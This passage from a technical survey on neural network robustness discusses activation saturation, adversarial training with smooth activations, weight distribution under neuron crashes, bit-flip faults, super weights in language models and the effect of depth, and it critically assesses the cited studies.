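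A designer could correct for both effects by enlarging the initial weights and the learning rate, but training would then produce the same effective weights as before, so the network would be no more robust to crashes. The upper limit at K = 1 is also unlikely to be general, since GELU, which is common in large networks, has a K of about 1.13.

### Saturated networks and adversarial inputs

A saturated neuron barely reacts to small changes, so a network of such neurons might resist adversarial examples. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) tested this idea in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They were inspired by the branches of biological neurons, which often respond like switches. During training on MNIST, they penalized every neuron whose sum lay outside the flat parts of its activation function. For sigmoids, the penalty was the slope at the current sum.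 They did not change the activation function, but the trained weights spread over a wider range, which can saturate neurons as a higher K does.

They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method. It computes the slope of the network's error with respect to each pixel (the gradient) and shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. Here the shift was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary sigmoid network classified none of the altered images correctly, and a network with adversarial training classified 82% correctly. The saturated network classified 94% correctly without training on altered images, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

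Attacks that took many small steps also usually failed, for some images even after 30 million steps. Nayebi and Ganguli examined the path from one image to another and found that the output of a saturated network stayed almost constant over long stretches and then changed abruptly. They argued that an attacker would struggle to make progress on the flat stretches.

Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks, in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, that the attacks had probably failed for numerical reasons. They trained their own saturated networks and found that more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero. The rest were about 16 orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, so they may have been rounding errors. For 97.9% of the images, the whole gradient was zero and the attack left the image unchanged.

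Rounding makes computed slopes of exactly zero likely. In 32-bit precision, a standard sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17. A program that computes the slope as sigmoid × (1 − sigmoid) then gets zero, although the true slope is slightly positive.

Brendel and Bethge avoided the problem by computing the gradient on a copy of the network with flatter sigmoids, which amounts to lowering K. They then gave the resulting images to the original network. For ReLU networks, they scaled down the sums in the output layer instead. The table shows the accuracy in their experiments.

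| Network | Ordinary images | Original attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary training | 98% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 98.7% | 0.2% | not tested |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The saturated networks were about as vulnerable as the ordinary ones. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat the original networks. They also did not repeat the multi-step attacks, which also use gradients and may have failed for the same reason.

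Their result also shows the limits of a small slope as evidence of robustness. The output may be almost constant around an image and still change abruptly a short distance away. Robustness to an attack of size 0.25 depends on the steepest change anywhere within that distance, which the slope at the image does not measure.

### Smooth activation functions in adversarial training

Activation functions can have the same K but differ in how suddenly their slope changes. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. Softplus, (1/α) × ln(1 + e^(αx)), is a smooth approximation of ReLU. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, so its K is also 1. A larger α makes the bend sharper.

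In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that the jump in ReLU's slope harms adversarial training, which uses gradients to alter images and to update the weights. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet photographs and attacked it with changes of up to 4 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. With ReLU, it classified 33.0% of the attacked images correctly.

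They then kept ReLU for computing the network's outputs but used the slope of softplus to compute gradients. Accuracy under attack rose to 34.5% when they used the softplus slope only to create altered images, to 35.8% when they used it only to update the weights, and to 36.9% when they used it for both. The finished networks all used ordinary ReLUs, so the improvement must have come from better weights.

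Using softplus throughout raised the figure to 38.7%, and SiLU, a smooth function defined as x × sigmoid(x), raised it to 42.3%. SiLU also improved accuracy on ordinary images by about a point. Smooth functions are also usually nonzero for negative sums, which could have explained the gain. Xie and colleagues therefore designed a smooth function that is zero for all negative sums. It still reached 40.3%.

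Another of their experiments is less conclusive. They varied a parameter of ELU, an activation function that is smooth only when the parameter is 1. Accuracy under attack fell by 7.9 points when they raised it to 2, but by only 0.5 points with CELU, a version that remains smooth. They attribute the difference to smoothness, but raising the parameter also increases ELU's steepest slope from 1 to 2, while CELU's stays at 1, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of smoothness from that of K.

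The benefit was less consistent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. In Xie and colleagues' tests, softplus raised accuracy under attack by 2.3 points, but SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) instead reported that SiLU did best on CIFAR-10, by about one point, and that the other smooth functions had no consistent advantage.

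Differences in training settings may explain the disagreement. According to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), accuracy under attack depends strongly on weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, while ordinary accuracy depends on it much less. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) chose a suitable weight decay for each activation function. Smooth functions, especially SiLU, then improved meaningfully on ReLU under advanced forms of adversarial training.

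*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that a smooth activation function can do worse than ReLU if its curvature, the rate at which its slope changes, is high. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) measured the effect of curvature in more detail in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied α from 1 to 50 in three families of smooth functions, including softplus and a generalized SiLU. Within each family, the maximum curvature is proportional to α, while K stays the same.

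Accuracy under attack was highest when the maximum curvature was between 4 and 10. For curvatures below 15, the three families gave nearly the same results, so the exact shape of the function seemed to matter little. The best range was the same for two network architectures, three adversarial training methods, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so small differences between neighbouring values may be noise, but the agreement across settings makes the pattern more credible.

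By this measure, the usual smooth functions curve too little. The maximum curvature is 0.25 for standard softplus, 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU, while ReLU's sharp corner has infinite curvature. Yu and colleagues suggest that too little curvature limits what the network can represent, while too much makes the training loss more sensitive to small changes in the weights. They measured this sensitivity and found it lowest in the same range of 4 to 10. This fits their explanation, but a correlation cannot show which property causes the robustness.

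The best range also depends on the scale of the signals, for much the same reason that K depends on the weights. Softplus with α = 10 gives the same result as standard softplus if we multiply the incoming sum by 10 and divide the output by 10. The networks in these experiments use batch normalization, which brings each neuron's sums to a standard spread and then multiplies them by a learned factor. Training can partly change the effective curvature by adjusting this factor. This may be why *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found it crucial for smooth functions to exempt the learned factors from weight decay. Weight decay pushes these factors towards zero, which makes the activation functions behave more like straight lines.

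## Large weights and how they are distributed

When a neuron crashes, the next layer loses the neuron's signal multiplied by a weight, so El Mhamdi and colleagues recommend low, evenly distributed weights. The advantage of an even distribution follows from simple arithmetic, at least in the worst case, but that of low weights is harder to establish because a network can often compute the same function with very different weights.

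### Ten weights with the same mean

Suppose a layer of ten sigmoid neurons feeds the output. In one network, all ten outgoing weights are 0.1. In another, one weight is 0.91 and the other nine are 0.01. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so both networks return almost 1 when every neuron outputs almost 1. The table shows how a single neuron crash affects the output at that point, along with the quantities in the bounds.

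| | Ten weights of 0.1 | One of 0.91, nine of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change after the most damaging crash | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Average change over the ten possible crashes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Erf for one crash | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Erf_av for one crash | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Width times largest weight | 1 | 9.1 |

A worst-case bound has to use the largest weight because any neuron may fail, including the one whose weight is 0.91. Erf_av uses the mean, so it is 0.1 for both networks. This is the correct average here, although Erf_av can be too low in deeper networks, as the four-neuron counterexample showed. But a designer who sees only the average would not learn that in one of the networks, one crash in ten removes 91% of the output.

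The largest weight is much less informative when the layer only passes on errors from earlier failures. If each of the ten neurons is off by 0.01, the output is off by at most 0.01 in both networks, because the weights add up to 1. Fep multiplies the error by the width and the largest weight, which gives a bound of 0.01 for the even network and 0.091 for the uneven one. If every neuron in three successive layers had the uneven incoming weights, the bound would be about 750 times too high. The row sums described earlier avoid this overestimate.

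Ten positive weights that add up to 1 cannot all be below 0.1, so the even network minimizes the worst-case effect of a single crash. But if the specification allows the output to change by only 0.05, any single crash in the even network exceeds that limit, while nine of the ten possible crashes in the uneven network stay within it. If a designer can protect the uneven network's most heavily weighted neuron, for instance by duplicating its circuit, any five of the others can fail without violating the specification.

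### Random crashes

When chips have random defects, the number of crashed neurons varies from chip to chip, so the spread of the error matters as well as its average. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 and crashes independently with probability p. The mean loss at the output is p times the sum of the weights, which is the same for both networks. The variance is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights. The sum of the squares is 0.1 for the even network and about 0.83 for the uneven one, so the uneven network's variance is about eight times as large.

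The sum of squared weights equals the number of weights times (mean² + variance). Two layers with the same width and mean weight can therefore differ in this sum only through the variance of their weights, which Erf_av leaves out.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare the two extremes in their 2019 paper. If n neurons contribute equally, each with a weight of 1/n, the variance of the error is about p/n. If the output depends on a single neuron, the variance is about p, so extra neurons make the output more reliable only if the network spreads the weight across them. With 100 neurons and p = 0.001, the standard deviation is about 0.003 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

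For deeper networks, they replace each weight with the neuron's effect on the final output, measured by how fast the output changes as the neuron's signal shrinks. The variance is then approximately p times the sum of the squared effects. Their proof requires wide layers, rare crashes, and neighbouring neurons that compute similar functions. Under these conditions, each neuron's effect shrinks as 1/n, so the variance again falls as 1/n. A trained network that depends on a few unusual neurons does not meet the last condition.

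### Scaling all the weights

To test the effect of low weights, El Mhamdi and colleagues took the random networks from the experiment on K, scaled their weights up and down, and measured the error Ω after crashes. With ReLU, the error grew as a fixed power of the scale, while with sigmoids it eventually levelled off.

The paper gives two values for this power. According to the text, multiplying the weights by 10 multiplies the error by 10^L, where L = 4 is the number of layers. According to the figure's caption, Erf grows by 10^(L+1). The network has five sets of weights: one from the inputs to the first layer, three between the four layers, and one to the output. In a ReLU network without biases, making one set ten times larger makes the output ten times larger. If the experiment scaled all five sets, the outputs of the intact and the damaged network both grew by a factor of 10^5, and so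 did their difference, so the caption is right.

The one-layer example from the beginning confirms the count. It has two sets of weights and returns 4 on the input (1, 0.5), or 1 if neuron A crashes. With all weights ten times larger, it returns 400, or 100 after the crash. The error rises from 3 to 300, a factor of 100, or 10^(1+1).

The text may give the smaller power because it holds C_l fixed in the formula. For a crash in the first layer, Erf has four weight factors, one each for the weights into the second, third and fourth layers and into the output. The weights from the inputs do not appear in the formula, but for ReLU they affect C_l, the largest output of any neuron in the layer. Including this effect gives five factors for a crash in any layer. For sigmoids, C_l stays at 1, and the bound grows by a factor that ranges from 10 for a crash in the last layer to 10^4 for a crash in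 the first.

This experiment, like the one on K, changes the function the network computes, and the ReLU network's error is larger only because its output is larger. The result confirms how errors multiply from layer to layer, but it does not show that a designer can make a network more robust by choosing smaller weights for the same task.

### Rescaling a single neuron

We can also change the largest weight without changing the function. If we multiply the incoming weights and the bias of one ReLU neuron by 10, its output becomes ten times larger for every input, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this exactly. If the neuron crashes, the next stage loses the same amount as before, so the network tolerates the same crashes.

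Rescaling does change the bound. For one crash in the small ReLU network, Erf was 9, the product of B's largest output and A's outgoing weight. Rescaling B by 10 raises its largest output to 30 and Erf to 90. Rescaling A by 10 instead gives A the largest output, 20, and leaves B with the largest outgoing weight, 0.5, so Erf is 10. Rescaling A by 1.5 gives both neurons a largest output of 3 and lowers A's outgoing weight to 2, so Erf is 6. The true maximum error is 6 in all four versions.

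The last version also suggests a remedy. In a single layer, if we rescale every neuron to have the same largest output, Erf for one crash equals the true maximum. Anyone comparing the largest weights of two ReLU networks should rescale the networks this way first, because otherwise the comparison may reflect only an arbitrary choice of scale.

Sigmoids do not allow this exchange, because multiplying a sigmoid's input by 10 does not multiply its output by 10. A sigmoid neuron's outgoing weight therefore has a more definite meaning, since it limits how much the neuron can contribute.

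Rescaling does affect a ReLU network's tolerance of altered weights. On the input (1, 0), neuron A outputs 2, so an error of 0.1 in its outgoing weight changes the network's output by 0.2. After we rescale A by 10, it outputs 20, and the same error changes the network's output by 2. But an error of 0.1 in A's first incoming weight now changes the network's output by 0.03 instead of 0.3. If each error is a fixed percentage of its weight, rescaling makes no difference. Whether large weights are a weakness therefore depends on what kind of error the hardware produces.

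### Bit errors in stored weights

Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The number 0.15625, for example, is 1.25 × 2^(−3). An error that flips one of the last bits of the fraction changes the number only slightly, but one that flips the highest bit of the exponent turns it into 1.25 × 2^125, or about 5 × 10^37.

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured how bit errors in parameters affect 19 image classifiers. In eight small networks trained on MNIST, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and tested the network after each flip. For larger networks, they used samples of parameters, bits and test images. They called a parameter vulnerable if an error in at least one of its bits lowered accuracy by more than 10% of its original value.

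In most of the networks, between 40% and 50% of the parameters were vulnerable, and each of the 19 networks had at least one parameter for which a single wrong bit reduced accuracy by more than 90%. Nearly all the damage came from errors in the exponent. In the five networks where the direction of the errors was compared, every harmful error changed a 0 to a 1. Most weights lie between −1 and 1, so changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can shrink them by at most about 1, and reversing the sign changes them by at most about 2. But changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 can make a weight so large that its signal overwhelms all the others.

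A weight's size before the error therefore offers little protection. A small weight can become the largest in the network if its highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1. Weights of 2 or more are safe from this most damaging error because that bit is already 1, and flipping it reduces the weight to almost 0.

Other measures also had little effect on the share of vulnerable parameters. Batch normalization and dropout made the weights smaller but lowered the share by at most 6.3 percentage points. Doubling the layer width left the share almost unchanged, so the wider networks had more vulnerable parameters in total. Over-provisioning with extra neurons can limit the damage from losing one if the network spreads its computation across them, but it does not limit the value that a single corrupted weight can add.

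The vulnerable share depended heavily on the activation function. ReLU blocks negative sums, so a huge negative weight is usually harmless except in the first and last layers. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with PReLU, which lets part of a negative sum through, the vulnerable share in a small MNIST network rose from 50% to 99%. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, they reduced the share from 47% to 3% by replacing ReLU with ReLU6, which never outputs more than 6. Both ReLU and ReLU6 have K = 1, so the improvement came from the ceiling on the signal, which plays the same role as the finite capacity C in El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's model of Byzantine neurons. Storing the weights in a format with a narrower range also reduced the share, from 50% to between 1% and 2% on MNIST.

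### Critical weights in language models

A weight can also be critical when the fault only removes it. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, and the model produced gibberish. They measured its perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, and its average accuracy on seven tasks. For comparison, they kept that weight and set 7,000 other unusually large weights to zero, some of them larger than the critical one.

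| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One critical weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Yu and colleagues call such weights super weights. They found no more than three in most of the models they examined and six in Phi-3-mini, which had the most. All the super weights were in down projections. A language model is a series of blocks, each containing a small network that expands the signal to many neurons and then reduces it again. The down projection is the matrix that reduces it.

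A super weight is influential because it multiplies the unusually large output of one neuron before the down projection, producing an enormous value. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, carry this value through the rest of the model at nearly the same size whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, the value fell by 75%, and the model assigned much more probability to common words and punctuation. After the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%, while the model without the super weight ranked "the" first, at 9%.

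When they restored the enormous value but left the weight at zero, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight must therefore have other effects, for example on the signals for other words in the text.

The size of a super weight is partly arbitrary, for the same reason as in the small ReLU network. In Llama, each neuron before the down projection outputs the product of two numbers, one of which is a plain weighted sum. If we multiply the weights in that sum by 10 and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by 10, the model computes the same function, but the super weight is one tenth the size. Setting this smaller weight to zero would do the same damage. SmoothQuant, a method for storing models with fewer bits, uses this freedom to rescale signals and weights in opposite directions so that both are easier to round.

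In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested how general the effect is by setting the published super weights of five models to zero. All five models collapsed. In OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, perplexity rose from 13 to almost 48,000. For each of 1,000 text samples, the same nine weights in this model produced the largest spikes in the signal, so the critical positions do not depend on the text.

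They then zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and accuracy and perplexity barely changed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, these weights were about 1.2, larger than the largest in OLMo-1B (0.83), yet removing them had no measurable effect on perplexity.

The experiment by Subramanian and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that some language models lack super weights. In the five other models, they selected weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues located super weights by the spikes they cause. The newer models may have critical weights that are not the largest, as Llama-7B does. The experiment does show that a designer cannot find a language model's critical weights by looking for the largest ones.

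A model can also depend on critical components larger than a single weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, a selector sends each word to a few of many small networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are critical to the model's computation. Spreading the weights evenly within each expert would not remove the model's dependence on those few experts.

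### Random errors in language models

If only a handful of weights among billions are critical, a random fault will almost never hit one. Average losses in accuracy are therefore small. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) introduced one random bit error per run into three language models with roughly four to nine billion weights and tested them on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on mathematics and programming.

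In long answers, errors in weights did more harm than errors in signals. On one programming test, average accuracy was 42.4% without errors, 40.2% when a signal was wrong while the model read the prompt, and 38.2% when a weight was wrong from that point on. Huang and colleagues explain that a wrong signal occurs in only one step of the computation, while a wrong weight affects every word that follows.

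They also found that the down projection was the most sensitive part of the last block. On a set of yes-or-no questions, errors in its output lowered the three models' accuracy from 82–85% to 72–77%. They suggest that reducing many signals to fewer concentrates the error. Super weights are also in down projections, but mostly in early blocks, and they are critical because of one specific connection. The shared location may therefore be a coincidence.

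Averages like these can hide rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model whose weights were stored as 8-bit integers, with random errors at a rate of 3 in 10,000 bits. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. Some of these failures could be reproduced with a single wrong bit. Integers have no exponent, so these errors could not make a weight astronomically large, and the outcome must have depended on which weights they hit.

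According to *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), random bit errors can lead a language model to produce hallucinations (false or unfounded statements) as well as obvious gibberish. A user might not notice from a hallucination that anything is wrong with the hardware.

### Training with faults

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, tested whether training can make language models less dependent on individual connections. They trained thousands of models with 8 million to 930 million parameters while randomly dropping groups of four products from the matrix multiplications. The dropped groups changed on every pass, so a model could not adapt to one fixed set of faults. Each fault removes a contribution, so it resembles a crash more than an exponent error, which would replace the contribution with a huge value.

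Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly when faults occurred during use. At high fault rates, those trained on more text could perform worse than those trained on less. McCourt and colleagues suggest that super weights may be the cause, citing evidence that the number of these weights grows during training. Models trained with faults lost almost no performance until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

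Training with faults protects a model, but the model needs more text and performs only as well as a smaller, fault-free one. McCourt and colleagues measure this loss by dividing the size of the equivalent fault-free model by the actual size. The ratio first fell as the models grew, but rose again beyond a certain size. The models may have learned a more efficient form of redundancy than keeping several copies of each signal, because simple copying should have made the ratio continue to fall. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models with 100 billion parameters, and a direct test would require about 100 million GPU hours.

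McCourt and colleagues did not determine how the weights of their fault-trained models differ from those of ordinary models. Training with faults may remove super weights, or it may leave the largest weights in place and build alternative paths around them. Setting individual weights to zero in the published models, as Yu and colleagues did with Llama-7B, could show which occurred.

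## Depth and width

In a deep network, an error can cross many layers before it reaches the output, and each layer can enlarge or shrink it. The effect of a single fault's distance from the output does not settle whether depth makes a network less robust, because changing the depth also changes how many neurons can fail, how large the signals are and what the network can learn.

### Distance from the output

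Each further layer multiplies a failure's contribution to Fep by K × N × w, where N is the width and w is the largest weight. The contribution therefore grows with each layer only if K exceeds 1/(N × w). For layers of 10 neurons, this threshold is 1 if the weights are 0.1 and 10 if they are 0.01.

A deeper network may be no more robust, even when errors shrink as they pass through layers. The table gives Fep for networks with 10 sigmoid neurons per layer, weights of 0.1 and K = 1/4.

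| Crashes | Bound with 2 layers | Bound with 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One in the first layer | 0.025 | 0.0000004 |
| One in the last layer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One in a random layer (average) | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| One in every layer | 0.123 | 0.129 |

The comparison depends on how we choose the crashes. If every neuron has the same small probability of crashing, the ten-layer network has five times as many crashes on average as the two-layer network, because it has 100 neurons instead of 20. Its expected bound is then about 7% higher.

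A figure by El Mhamdi and colleagues contradicts their introduction's advice to build shallow networks when K is below 1 and deep ones when K is above 1. It plots the average error after one crash against K for crashes at depths 1, 2 and 3, where depth means distance from the output. Crashes farther from the output caused smaller errors when K was below 1 and larger errors when K was above 1. The figure fits the formula better than the advice does, so the introduction probably swaps the two cases. But even the corrected advice would rest on a confusion between the position of a crash and the depth of the network, as the table shows.

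The formula also doesn't predict that the curves will cross at K = 1. If the average weight of about 4 is used instead of the largest, each four-neuron layer in their random networks would multiply an error by about 16K, which puts the threshold near K = 0.06. Saturation slows error growth in sigmoid networks and can move the measured crossing to a higher K, but its position depends on the weights and widths.

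### Errors that partly cancel

Fep adds all errors as if they had the same sign, but many of them cancel when the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. If v is the mean squared weight, the mean squared error in a neuron's sum is v times the sum of the squared incoming errors. ReLU sets about half of the sums to zero, so a layer of N neurons multiplies the typical size of an error by about K × √(N × v/2).

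This quantity depends on initialization, the rule for choosing the random starting weights. He initialization, a common rule for ReLU networks, sets v to 2 divided by the number of incoming connections. In layers of equal width, the typical factor is then exactly K, so K = 1 is a real threshold in this special case. The older LeCun initialization uses half that v, which gives a factor of about 0.71K.

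In a layer of 100 neurons with He initialization, the average absolute weight is about 0.11. Multiplying this by the width gives a worst-case error growth factor of 11K per layer, while the typical error in the same network grows only by a factor of K.

### Average sensitivity and initialization

In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied how depth, width and initialization together affect a network's response to altered inputs. They multiply a random change to the input, of size at most ε, by the network's slope at that input. They then average the size of the result over inputs, changes and initial weights, and call this average perturbation stability. This section calls it average sensitivity, because a larger value means a less robust network.

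The small ReLU network from the beginning shows how average sensitivity differs from a Lipschitz constant. Where both neurons are active, the network's steepest slope is 8.2, but its average sensitivity is about 3.5 per unit of ε, because most random changes do not point in the steepest direction. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. If a network takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input, a random change affects one of its outputs on average about 1/35 as much as the worst change in the same ball.

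Zhu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the average sensitivity of fully connected ReLU networks. With He initialization, the bound per unit of ε is, up to a constant factor,

√(L³ × m/d) × e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d),

where L is the number of layers including the output, m the width, d the number of inputs and o the number of outputs. Depth appears only in the first term, which grows polynomially with L in narrow networks and vanishes once the width is much larger than L³. With 10 layers, 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the first term is about 13 at a width of 1,000 and 0.005 at a width of 10,000, while the second term stays at 0.11. The omitted constants make these numbers illustrative only. The bound behaves in almost the same way under neural tangent kernel (NTK) initialization, which scales the first and last layers differently.

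With LeCun initialization, the same expression has an additional factor of (√2/2)^(L−2), which is about 0.06 for 10 layers. ReLU removes about half of the squared signal in each layer. LeCun initialization lacks the larger weights that He initialization uses to offset this loss, so signals and errors both shrink with depth.

Zhu and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384 on MNIST. Average sensitivity rose with depth under He initialization and fell with depth under LeCun initialization, as the bounds suggest. This agreement is useful because an upper bound can rise with depth even when the sensitivity does not.

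However, the apparent benefit of depth under LeCun initialization is largely a matter of scale. Dividing every weight of a bias-free He network by √2 turns it into a LeCun network. With 10 layers, this makes its outputs, sensitivity and margins all 32 times smaller. Before training, the two networks therefore classify every input identically, and exactly the same changes to an input alter its classification. (The factor in the bound is 16 rather than 32 because the formula for He initialization omits a constant factor of 2.) Training may not preserve this equivalence, but Zhu and colleagues note that deep LeCun networks are hard to train because the signal fades.

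The results for deep networks also assume lazy training, in which a network learns while its weights stay close to their initial values. The analysis of training with large weight changes covers only networks with a single hidden layer. A small average effect from random input changes doesn't rule out a rare direction that an attacker could exploit.

### The worst case in random networks

An attacker looks for the steepest direction, so the Lipschitz constant is more relevant than the average slope. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) bounds the constant's expected value for random weights using a version of the product bound, which multiplies one factor per layer. Each factor is (√h_in + √h_out) × σ, where h_in and h_out are the widths before and after the weights and σ is the weights' standard deviation.

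With He initialization and every layer of width h, the factor per layer is 2√h × √(2/h), or about 2.8, so the bound for ten layers is about 33,000. But 2.8 is roughly the most that such a layer can stretch any vector. The network reaches the bound only if every layer receives a vector in the direction it stretches most and ReLU leaves each layer's output unchanged. Independent random layers rarely line up in this way.

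*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) derived a bound on the local Lipschitz constant that grows much more slowly with depth. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proved matching upper and lower bounds for wide networks without biases. The table compares how the estimates grow. The first two are the versions that Zhu and colleagues converted to average sensitivity under NTK initialization.

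| Estimate | Growth with depth L | Growth with width m |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, upper bound | 2^(1.5L) | √m |
| Wu and colleagues, upper bound | √L at the widths the proof requires | √m |
| Zhu and colleagues, upper bound on the average | L^1.5 in narrow networks, none in very wide ones | rises, then falls to a constant |
| Dirksen and colleagues, no biases, both bounds | √(1 + ln L) | none in very wide networks |
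| Dirksen and colleagues, with biases, upper bound | √L | √(ln m) |

According to the formula without biases, the Lipschitz constant is about 1.8 times as large with 10 hidden layers as with one, and about 2.4 times as large with 100. The matching lower bound shows that depth does make random networks steeper in the worst case, but very slowly.

However, the result requires very wide layers, with a width at least of the order of d × L⁶ × (1 + ln L). For 784 inputs and 10 hidden layers, this expression is about 2.6 billion, although the unknown constant could change the required width considerably. For networks with biases, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor that grows with depth. But Dirksen and colleagues prove that adding biases to a ReLU network can never lower its Lipschitz constant. Very far from the origin, the signals are so large that the network behaves almost as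 if it had no biases.

Random networks are easy to disturb even when their slope changes only slowly with depth. In the setting of Dirksen and colleagues, an input of length 1 produces an output of about 1, while the slope is of the order of √d, where d is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, a well-chosen change of length 0.04 can therefore change the output by about 1, whether the network is shallow or deep.

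### Depth in adversarial training

Weights are no longer independent after training, so these results do not directly predict the robustness of a trained network. Earlier studies had suggested that adversarial training needs deeper and wider networks. Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, a classifier that processes an image in three stages at decreasing resolution, normally with five blocks of two layers in each stage. They trained a network for each of the 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, then attacked each one by changing pixel values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

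More parameters did not reliably improve robustness. Some networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and among networks of about 20 million, accuracy under attack varied by about 6 percentage points depending on how the blocks were divided among the stages. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It reached about 54% accuracy under attack with half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th.

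The best network is also slightly deeper than the standard one, with 17 blocks instead of 15, so total depth cannot explain its advantage. Huang and colleagues varied one stage at a time and found that removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust, while removing them from the last stage made it more robust. They suggest that early layers need enough capacity to learn the altered images, while extra capacity in the last stage mainly makes the network steeper.

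The theoretical bound does not account for this difference between stages. Each convolutional layer contributes a factor that grows with the size of the image it processes and with the square root of its number of channels (separate feature maps). In this architecture, each new stage halves the image's height and width and doubles the number of channels. If all weights have the same variance, a layer in the first stage therefore contributes a larger factor than one in the last. Removing early blocks would then lower the bound most, but this reduced robustness in the experiment. The explanation must involve what the layers learn, or how training changes the size and alignment of their weights.

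*RobArch* (2023) reports a similar pattern for variants of ResNet-50, which has four stages. Versions with five or six stages were significantly less robust, but each added stage also halves the image resolution, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. Among four-stage versions, robustness improved when successive stages became deeper and the last one was much shallower. The study also found that combining the best individual settings did not always produce a better network, so general rules about depth are hard to transfer.

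### Altered weights in deeper networks

Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, slightly changed a network's weights so that it still classified ordinary images well but became more vulnerable to altered ones. An owner who tested only accuracy on ordinary images might not notice the damage.

The researchers adversarially trained VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier without skip connections, on CIFAR-10. They also trained deeper and wider versions, then allowed every weight to change by up to 2% or 4% of its value. The table gives the accuracy on attacked images.

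| Network | Original weights | Changes up to 2% | Changes up to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 45% | 38% | 30% |
| 8 more layers | 47% | 37% | 32% |
| 16 more layers | 44% | 35% | 27% |
| 24 more layers | 43% | 30% | 20% |
| 32 more layers | 44% | 28% | 19% |
| Twice as wide | 44% | 39% | 31% |
| 2.5 times as wide | 44% | 35% | 30% |

Adding eight layers made little difference, but the networks with 24 or 32 more layers lost much more robustness than the original. Having more weights for the attacker to change cannot alone explain the deeper networks' greater loss, because the wider networks also have more weights and lost about as much robustness as the original.

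Yu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently deep network has such harmful weight changes. In the proof, they change each layer's weights only in directions that preserve the signals for a chosen input, so its classification stays the same. Each layer can still add at least a fixed amount to the square of the output's slope, so with enough layers the slope can become as large as the attacker wants. The proof assumes that the original slope stays below a fixed limit as layers are added and that every layer keeps a minimum influence on the output. These assumptions may not hold in every trained network.

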